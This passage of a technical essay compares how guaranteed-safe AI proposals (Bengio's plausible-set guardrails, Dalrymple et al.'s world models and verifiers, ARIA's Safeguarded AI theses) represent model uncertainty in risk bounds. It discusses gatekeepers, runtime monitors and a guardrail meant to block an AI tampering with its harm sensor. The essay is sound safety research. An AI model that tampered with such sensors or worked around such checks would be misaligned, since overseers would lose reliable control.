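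They also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large α this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The guarantee does not cover such large values of α. Each list has a prior of about 0.001, so a δ of 5 percent requires an α below 0.00005.

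Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10 percent risk per action. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93 percent chance of dying. The theorem bounds the harm from each action, so bounding the harm from a whole mission requires treating the mission as one action or adding up the risks.

In later work from Bengio's group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes back to using the posterior itself. It describes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm if the system gives an answer and if it withholds it, and that withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior captures the real hazards, so a correct theory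 with little posterior probability can again be outweighed by the others. The paper also adds a limit on the harm from the whole deployment, since many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, but someone still has to check or assume that the ideal posterior meets this limit.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the cautious approach. Developers often keep a reward-seeking agent close to a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. The paper proposes a stricter principle, which rules out anything the person might not do.

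### A demonic choice with a side condition

In a program logic, the plausible set becomes a demonic choice at the start of the program. It suits pGCL, which allows only finite demonic choices. After 95 safe trials, the robot program begins

```
( p := 0.001  ⊓  p := 0.02 ) ;  k := 10 ;  …
```

A theorem prover can check the bound of 18.3 percent as before, but not the side condition that the true theory is one of the two options. That condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible data, so the certificate must either state δ separately or add it to the risk, as with a confidence region. After 333 safe trials, the sum of 1.0 percent and 1 percent is still within the limit.

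When a theory leaves the plausible set, the new program refines the old one, so earlier bounds still hold. But a theory can also return. If the robot crashes on the crossing after the 95 safe ones, the weight of p = 0.05 rises to about 0.004, which puts that theory back in the set. The bound is then 40.1 percent again, and the proof for two options no longer covers the program.

The developers could leave a deleted theory out even if it regains weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the plausible set at every moment, so it is also in the intersection of all the sets so far. Every deletion can therefore be permanent, and the probability of ever deleting the true theory is still at most δ, here 1 percent. Each program then refines the one before it, and the data justify each refinement. But if a deleted theory quickly regains weight, that is a warning that the true theory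 may have been deleted, and a prudent developer would put the theory back.

### Choosing α without knowing the true theory's prior

The guarantee requires α to be less than δ · prior(true), but nobody knows which theory is true. With three theories, developers can use the smallest of the three priors instead, but an infinite list has no smallest prior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth, and acknowledges that programmers will have to estimate that prior. Under Solomonoff's rule, if the true theory is 100 bits long and δ is 0.01, α must be less than 8 · 10⁻³³. Developers who choose α are therefore deciding how complicated the true theory can be before the guarantee no longer covers it. They make much the same judgement when they write a demonic list, but here they express it as one number.

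Statisticians have a rule that avoids the estimate. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) tracks the ratio prior(i)/w(i). For the true theory, this ratio starts at 1 whatever the prior, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Developers can therefore keep each theory until its weight falls to δ times its prior. With the robot's three theories, the rule drops M2 after 244 safe crossings instead of 333. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a related method that compares each theory with a running estimate instead of a prior-weighted mixture.

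However, this rule cannot exclude far-fetched theories that fit the data, such as the one in which the crashes begin right after the trials. Even if that theory's prior was one in a billion, the rule keeps it because its weight is no lower than its prior, and the bound is therefore 1. The plausible set excludes it because its weight is below α. A useful bound has to exclude some theories because their priors are low, and the guarantee is then lost if the true theory has a very low prior.

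### Over-caution and missing theories

A small α has the opposite problem, because simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful may stay in the set no matter how much data arrive. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea. Its agent can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. When its expected reward falls low enough, it hands control to a mentor, and a theorem limits the number of such steps to a constant. The mentor must be available and know what to do, and the performance guarantee also depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

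Caution helps when the data cannot distinguish two theories. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that interpret the harm variable differently. In the first it means that harm has occurred, and in the second that a sensor has recorded harm. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and an average could give too little weight to the first. With a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both theories until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

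If the true theory is not on the list, the bound can get worse as data accumulate. Suppose again that the real crash probability is 0.03, so the risk is 26.3 percent. The initial bound of 40.1 percent is valid, although none of the three theories is right. But 0.02 fits the data better than 0.05, so after about 2,900 trials 0.05 will typically have left the set, and the bound falls to 18.3 percent, which is below the real risk. By then the robot will have crashed about 87 times, compared with the 58 crashes expected at a probability of 0.02. Developers would notice this discrepancy if they compared the leading theory with the record, but the posterior doesn't show it because it only ranks the theories against each other.

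The posterior may not settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, which could put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. The posterior probability of each theory comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. If heads means harm, the plausible set will sometimes contain only the second theory and give a bound of 0.4, below the true probability of 0.5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends worst-case evaluation when the list of theories may be incomplete, but someone still has to decide what the worst case includes.

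### Weighted sets of probabilities

The plausible set either includes a theory fully or excludes it. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, instead let a theory's influence shrink gradually. Each distribution in their set has a weight between 0 and 1, and the largest weight is 1. After an observation, they update each distribution by Bayes' rule, multiply its weight by the probability it had given to the observation, and rescale the weights so that the largest is 1 again. Because the weights need not add up to 1, every theory in an infinite list can start with a weight of 1, even though no uniform prior exists over a countably infinite list.

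Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that falls down some stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten cupcakes are broken, depending on the height of the stairs, and the client will accept at most one broken cupcake. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay to check. Halpern and Leung compare these options by regret, which is the best option's payoff minus the chosen option's. For each option, they multiply the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then pick the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are unbroken, which lowers the weight of "ten broken" to 0.39.

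| Option | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken | Weighted maximum before the report | Weighted maximum after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot should check before the report and continue after it. With an unweighted set, it would still check after hearing that the first 990 cakes were unbroken, because each distribution still assigns probability 1 to its own number of broken cakes.

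The weights are less suitable for a risk bound. Suppose M1 and M2 both start with a weight of 1, and we multiply each model's risk, instead of its regret, by its weight. After ten safe crossings, M2's weight is 0.825 and the largest weighted risk is 15.1 percent. The infra-Bayesian update with no penalty for trial crashes gives the same figure, which is too low if M2 is right. A threshold avoids this problem because a theory that passes it keeps its full risk. Halpern and Leung object that a similar rule by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which drops distributions with a low relative likelihood, needs a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. In the plausible set, the cut-off α at least has a known connection to the probability that the bound fails.

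Halpern and Leung stress that their update is appropriate only if a single stable distribution generates all the observations, so it would not suit a coin whose bias changes between tosses. Regret also depends on which options are available. If the delivery robot gains a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the maximum regret before the passer-by's report becomes 10,000 for continuing and 14,999 for checking. Continuing now ranks above checking, even though the robot would not choose the new option, which has a maximum regret of 20,000.

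## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals assume about model uncertainty

Halpern also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which divides a safety proof into a world model, a specification and a verifier. The paper groups seven research agendas together because they all aim at quantitative guarantees, but these agendas have no common treatment of model uncertainty. Two systems could both have a guaranteed risk of at most 5 percent, even if one meets that bound under every plausible model and the other only on average across the models.

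### A single model, a set or a distribution

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires a quantitative guarantee from a verifier. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. For the robot, M1 alone gives a risk of 1.0 percent, the set of M1 and M2 gives 18.3 percent, and a distribution with a credence of 0.05 in M2 gives 1.9 percent. Developers with a risk limit of 5 percent could therefore meet it by choosing M1 alone or the distribution, and still satisfy this part of the definition.

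The world model should also cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects by allowing more behaviours than may really occur. This slightly favours sets, because adding a model to a set never lowers a worst-case bound. Adding a model to a distribution takes weight away from the others, so the average risk can fall if the new model is harmless.

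Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. They call this a key challenge and do not settle on a formalism. Their most specific suggestion is to use nondeterminism to model people. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, any of which may involve chance, and the verifier checks the specification for every combination of behaviours. They suggest this because an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a human-level AI, and they doubt that anyone could also make it interpretable.

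This puts "for every combination" outside the probability, like a demonic choice at the start of a program. But a behaviour can itself be a reaction to what the system does. If the modeller includes a cyclist who swerves the same way as the robot, the bound in the obstacle example rises from 1/2 to 1. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the set includes such reactions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table is inferred from their descriptions.

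| Level | World model | How doubt about the model enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions implicit in the training data | no explicit place |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | no explicit place |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models | a distribution over models |
| 3 | one or more causal models, fully audited by experts | a distribution, if there are several |
| 4 | models verified as sound abstractions of physics | a set, where one abstract state covers many physical ones |
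| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | the set of all worlds |

Level 5 is a demonic choice over everything. The possible worlds include one in which every crossing ends in a crash, so the robot's bound would be 1. This level suits claims that do not depend on the surroundings, such as that a translated program gives the same output as the original for every input. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. They suggest mixing levels within one system, for example by using Level 5 for sensors and weaker models for social behaviour.

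### The formal appendix

An appendix to the paper gives the definition in mathematical form. In words, its four parts are

```
policy         :  past observations and actions  →  distribution over actions
world model    :  state, action  →  set of distributions over (observation, next state)
specification  :  policy, world model  →  number between 0 and 1
verifier       :  policy, world model  →  set of numbers between 0 and 1
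```

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible range, such as a crash probability of at most 0.05. According to a footnote, the world model may return a single distribution or a credal set.

The formal version has only one world model, but it can still express a set of models or a distribution over them. The modeller adds the unknown p to the state, lets the first step choose its value, and keeps the value fixed afterwards. The first step then returns one of these sets:

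```
demonic choice :  { p = 0.001 ,  p = 0.02 }
prior          :  { p = 0.02 with probability 0.05, otherwise p = 0.001 }
credal set     :  { p = 0.02 with probability q, otherwise p = 0.001,
                    for every q from 0.01 to 0.10 }
```

If the specification is the largest crash probability over ten crossings, the three representations from the robot example give 18.3, 1.9 and 2.7 percent. The appendix does not include this encoding, but its types allow it. All three therefore count as world models in the same formal sense, and a regulator would have to inspect the model to find out which representation the developers used.

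If the modeller leaves p out of the state, the definition gives a separate set for each state and action. This makes the model rectangular, so the bound for two tosses of the coin of unknown bias is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The definition places almost no restriction on how the specification turns these sets into a number. The specification could take the largest crash probability or the smallest, which is 1.0 percent for the robot. It could also let the worst case depend on earlier coin tosses, which gives the obstacle program a value of 1, or require it to be fixed beforehand, which gives 1/2. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides the order of the quantifiers. The definition also has no initial state, so uncertainty about the starting state has to be expressed in the specification or through an artificial first step.

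The verifier "computes or estimates" the specification's value, so its answer does not have to be a sound bound. Dalrymple and colleagues require soundness only at the top two of their eleven verifier levels. For verifiers that keep running, the appendix as printed requires each set of values to contain all the earlier sets. Each set was probably meant to be contained in the earlier ones instead, because the footnote describes estimates that become more accurate over time.

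### The first ARIA thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI controller to operate only if there is a proof that the controller is safe enough. AI systems help experts write the world model and search for the proof, and a small, formally verified program checks the result.

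Dalrymple contrasts this with current evaluations, which estimate how often a model behaves unsafely on a finite list of questions. He wants a bound of the form

```
for every C in I :    P( the trajectory is unsafe, given C )   ≤   p
```

where p is now the permitted risk and I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. His diagram has C exchanging inputs and outputs with the AI system, so C seems to describe a whole environment and not just its starting state. Chance is inside the probability and C is outside it, which is the order of a demonic choice at the start of a program. If I contains M1 and M2, the robot's bound is 18.3 percent.

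The guarantee then depends on which environments count as "plausible" enough to include. Human reviewers approve every change to the models that define I, but Dalrymple gives no rule for deciding which environments qualify. Bengio and colleagues, in their oracle work, use a threshold on posterior weight to decide this.

He also wants Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A footnote lists three candidates: a construction by Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli, one from Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian work, and the convex powerset monad.

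In an appendix to a later revision, Dalrymple describes the first two as much the same structure. Both use closed convex sets of distributions in which some probability may be missing because a run never produces a result. The sets are also "⊥-closed", which means that if they contain a distribution, they also contain every version of it with more probability missing. One version has all of it missing, so the lower expectation of any non-negative quantity is 0. A verifier using these sets can therefore prove an upper bound on the probability of a crash, but no useful lower bound on the probability that an ambulance arrives. The convex powerset monad gives both kinds of bound but assumes that every run produces a result.

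Dalrymple includes Knightian uncertainty because many spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure. For example, there is no obvious uniform distribution over all the ways people might use a new road. Writing online as davidad, he makes a related argument about bets on a coin of unknown bias and a twenty-sided die. As with Ellsberg's urn, no single prior can justify a preference for the bet with known odds. If the die bet wins 45 percent of the time, then under any prior, even one over all computable hypotheses, at least one side of the coin is a better bet, because one side must have a probability of at least 50 percent.

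A credal set with a worst-case rule can justify the preference, but that does not make it wise. A gambler who picks a side by tossing a fair coin will win half the time, whatever the bias of the coin they are betting on.

Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, noticed that the candidate monads are not commutative and asked whether naming variables would solve the problem. Liell-Cock and Staton's named unknowns solve it for programs without loops, but not for runs that produce no result, which the workshop's question also covered.

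### One resolution for two runs

The thesis gives an example of a safety specification that compares what happens with the AI controller to what would have happened without it. In words, the formula is

```
average over ω of
   [ some person is harmed in the run with the AI controller and ω,
     and the same person is unharmed in the run with "do nothing" and ω ]   <   0.0001
```

where ω settles all the unknowns in the model. Both runs use the same ω, and Dalrymple's explanation likewise refers to a single resolution of the unknowns.

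Suppose a tree falls on a pedestrian with probability 0.01, whatever the robot does. If both runs share ω, the tree falls in both or in neither, so the value is 0. If each run had its own ω, the value would be 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099. This is 99 times the limit, so the robot would fail because of an accident it did not cause.

With demonic choice, the gap is even larger. If nobody can put a probability on the tree falling, a demon that decides once for both runs again gives 0. A demon that decides separately can drop the tree only in the run with the robot, which gives 1. A verifier can avoid this in pGCL by putting both runs in one program with separate copies of the variables:

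```
choose the unknowns ;  run with the AI controller ;  run with "do nothing"
```

The second run must not make any new choices about the tree. With named unknowns, both runs would use the same name for it.

Chance events need the same treatment, which requires more detail than a world model usually contains. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person is harmed, so the probability of harm is 1/2 whether or not the robot is present.

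| How the two runs are related | Harm with the robot | Harm without it | Value of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same side of the coin causes harm in both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| each run has its own coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| opposite sides cause harm | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No experiment on whole trips can distinguish these cases, because each trip happens either with the robot or without it. The formal appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues has the same limitation. Its world models return distributions for each action but do not record which chance events would have stayed the same under a different action. The counterfactual specification needs a structural causal model, in which chance events are inputs that keep their values when the action changes. If the probability of harm is h with the robot and g without it, the distributions only place the value between max(0, h − g) and min(h,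 1 − g). For the falling tree, the upper bound is 0.01, so a verifier that used it would again attribute the harm to the robot.

The formula also averages over ω, which requires a probability distribution over all the unknowns. If some of them are Knightian, a worst case has to go somewhere, and there are two natural places for it:

```
largest over k of  ( average over ω of  harm(k, ω) )
average over ω of  ( largest over k of  harm(k, ω) )
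```

The first treats the Knightian unknown k like the parked lorry, and the second treats it like the cyclist. Dalrymple does not choose between them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), an August revision, adds "adversarial minimisation" and regret calculations to the operations a specification language would need, and cites Halpern and Leung's weighted regret rule. This suggests that a worst case is intended, but the order is still open.

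Another formula in the thesis describes the properties that certificates would typically prove:

```
for every θ :    l(θ)   ≤   P( B at time t₁ , given A at time t₀ )   ≤   u(θ)
```

The upper limit u may depend on the unknown θ, so a certificate for the robot could give 1.0 percent for M1 and 18.3 percent for M2 instead of only the larger figure. The regulator could then take the maximum, apply a prior or use a range of priors without asking for a new proof. Dalrymple does not mention this use of the formula, but it would separate what the theorem prover can establish from the judgement about which model to believe.

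ARIA's August revision also allowed weaker verifiers, at Level 7. Dalrymple and colleagues had written that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the distance between the verifier's estimate and complete coverage is known. At Level 7, software searches for the worst resolution of the nondeterministic variables but is guaranteed to find it only as its running time goes to infinity. Like gradient search in IMP, this search gives evidence about the risk but no upper bound on it.

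### The second thesis and the funded projects

The programme now has a different director and different aims. The second thesis titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI has progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building mathematical tools and chose cybersecurity as the first area of application.

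Ammann keeps the requirement for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and the comparison with doing nothing, but no longer asks for a single monad and names no candidates. She describes imprecise probabilistic models as a later stage on a path that starts with deterministic ones, so a method for proving bounds with credal sets is still a goal of the programme.

Starting with software makes model uncertainty easier to handle, because the text of a program is known exactly. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

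Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models of things like epidemics or the climate may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistency proof could show that the parts of a model do not contradict each other, but M1 and M2 are each consistent, so a regulator could not use such a proof to decide which risk figure to use.

ARIA lists 22 funded theory projects, which together are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The list includes aims and team leaders but no results, and in May 2026 Ammann still described the definition as a goal of the programme.

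Several team leaders have, however, published work on these problems. Sam Staton co-developed named unknowns and IMP, Alexandra Silva co-authored the demonic outcome logic, and Vanessa Kosoy co-originated infra-Bayesianism. Their approaches differ on basic points. In Staton's theory, for example, the programmer names each unknown, while in Kosoy's, updated values depend on what would have happened in branches that did not occur. A single language would have to reconcile these approaches or choose between them. Infra-Bayesianism predates the programme by several years, so it is not evidence of what the funding has achieved.

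### Posteriors, physics and contracts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Bengio and his co-authors summarize his agenda, in which a neural network learns to sample theories of the world in proportion to their posterior probability. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, but they expect the network's distribution to approach the true posterior with more training. If the guarantee is an average over the sampled theories, it has the same meaning as the robot's 1.9 percent, with the approximation error added.

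Bengio's proposed design, Scientist AI, explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. His group's oracle theorems use a worst case over plausible theories, while the group's 2026 guardrail uses the posterior itself, so anyone issuing a certificate based on this agenda would have to state which rule they used.

Dalrymple and colleagues place learned distributions of this kind at Level 2 of their scale. They describe a test in which auditors check whether the distribution gives enough credence to particular models that humans have written. If M2 were a published model and the network gave it almost no weight, auditors would find this, but they could not use the test to find that a model nobody has written down is missing.

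Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro try to avoid learned models altogether. As the joint paper describes their proposal, engineers build "provably compliant systems" from simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors. Each part comes with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. More complex systems inherit their guarantees from these parts.

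A proof about every atom in a device would be far too long, so the proposal needs simplified models that are sound abstractions of the physics, meaning that every step the physical system can take corresponds to a step in the simplified model. Suppose the abstract state "icy road" covers many physical surfaces, with crash probabilities from 0.01 to 0.02. No single probability is right for all of them, so a sound model has to either allow the whole range, as a set of distributions, or split the state into smaller ones.

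Physics also leaves out facts about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on the details of human cells as well as on physical law. Someone has to infer these details from data, and they again call for a conservative treatment that uses both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Proofs from physics therefore reduce uncertainty about the dynamics, but uncertainty about everything else still needs a representation.

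Verified AI, the agenda of Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, focuses on dividing a large proof into parts. It includes fifteen principles for systems with machine-learned components. Some components have no formal specification. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image, although one can specify that the whole car must not hit one. Seshia and colleagues propose techniques that infer a contract for each component from the specification of the whole system. They also connect design-time proofs with checks made while the system runs.

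A contract states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In a program logic, the verifier treats the choice among all surroundings that meet those assumptions as demonic, so the bound is a worst case over them. If the guarantees are probabilities, two contracts can still share an unknown, as the robot's two brakes do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that failure rates of at most 1/n for two redundant components combine to at most 1/n² only if the failures are independent.

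### The objection that the world is too complex

The objection Dalrymple and colleagues discuss most directly is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. They give three replies.

The first reply is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee where the model is less reliable. They illustrate this with the footnote bound for a model that may be wrong at each step. This is sound in principle, but the required numbers are hard to reach. By the contamination rule, meeting a limit of 0.0001, as in Dalrymple's example, requires more than 99.99 percent confidence in the model. Meeting the same limit from test runs alone would take about 128,000 independent trials of the whole task without any harm. A world model reduces the number of trials needed by combining what engineers know about the parts, but the bound also depends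 on assumptions about how the parts interact.

Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If AI can predict the world well enough to do this, it should also be possible to build accurate world models. This does not quite follow, because a system with a dangerous plan needs to predict only what matters to that plan and can correct course along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound the harm across everything that might happen. A model good enough for planning may also be a neural network that no human can audit.

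The third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Regulators can then challenge each assumption, as they do in other safety-critical industries. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one. But a reader of the certificate may look only at the final number, and the same number can come from a worst case, an average or one trusted model.

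The proposals also include safeguards against errors in the model. Software compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Developers can also limit the guarantee to a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. Monitoring works best when an error can be detected before it causes harm, but if the model's probability of the robot crashing is too low, the only evidence of the error is extra crashes.

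### The proposals compared

The meanings given for the bounds in this table are inferred from the formulas and descriptions above. Where a proposal allows several representations of uncertainty, the meaning of its bound depends on which one the developers choose.

| Proposal | Representation of model uncertainty | Meaning of the bound | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition by Dalrymple and colleagues | a single model, a set or a distribution | risk in one model, worst case or average | which representation to use, and when |
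| Formal appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues | a set of distributions for each state and action | whatever the specification computes from these sets | worst or best case, and what each choice may depend on |
| Deployment bound in the first thesis by Dalrymple | every environment in a family, with chance inside each | worst case over the family | which environments are plausible |
| Counterfactual bound in the first thesis by Dalrymple | a distribution over ω, shared by two runs | average probability of harming someone who would otherwise be unharmed | where Knightian unknowns go |
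| Second thesis by Ammann | both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty | upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing | the formalism and the order of the quantifiers |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | a posterior over theories | posterior average, or worst case over theories with enough weight | how to choose the prior and correct errors in the posterior |
| Provably compliant systems | physical law, with sets where the model is simplified | worst case over physical states that meet the assumptions | starting conditions and human behaviour |
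| Verified AI | contracts with assumptions about the surroundings | worst case over surroundings that meet the assumptions | unknowns shared between components |
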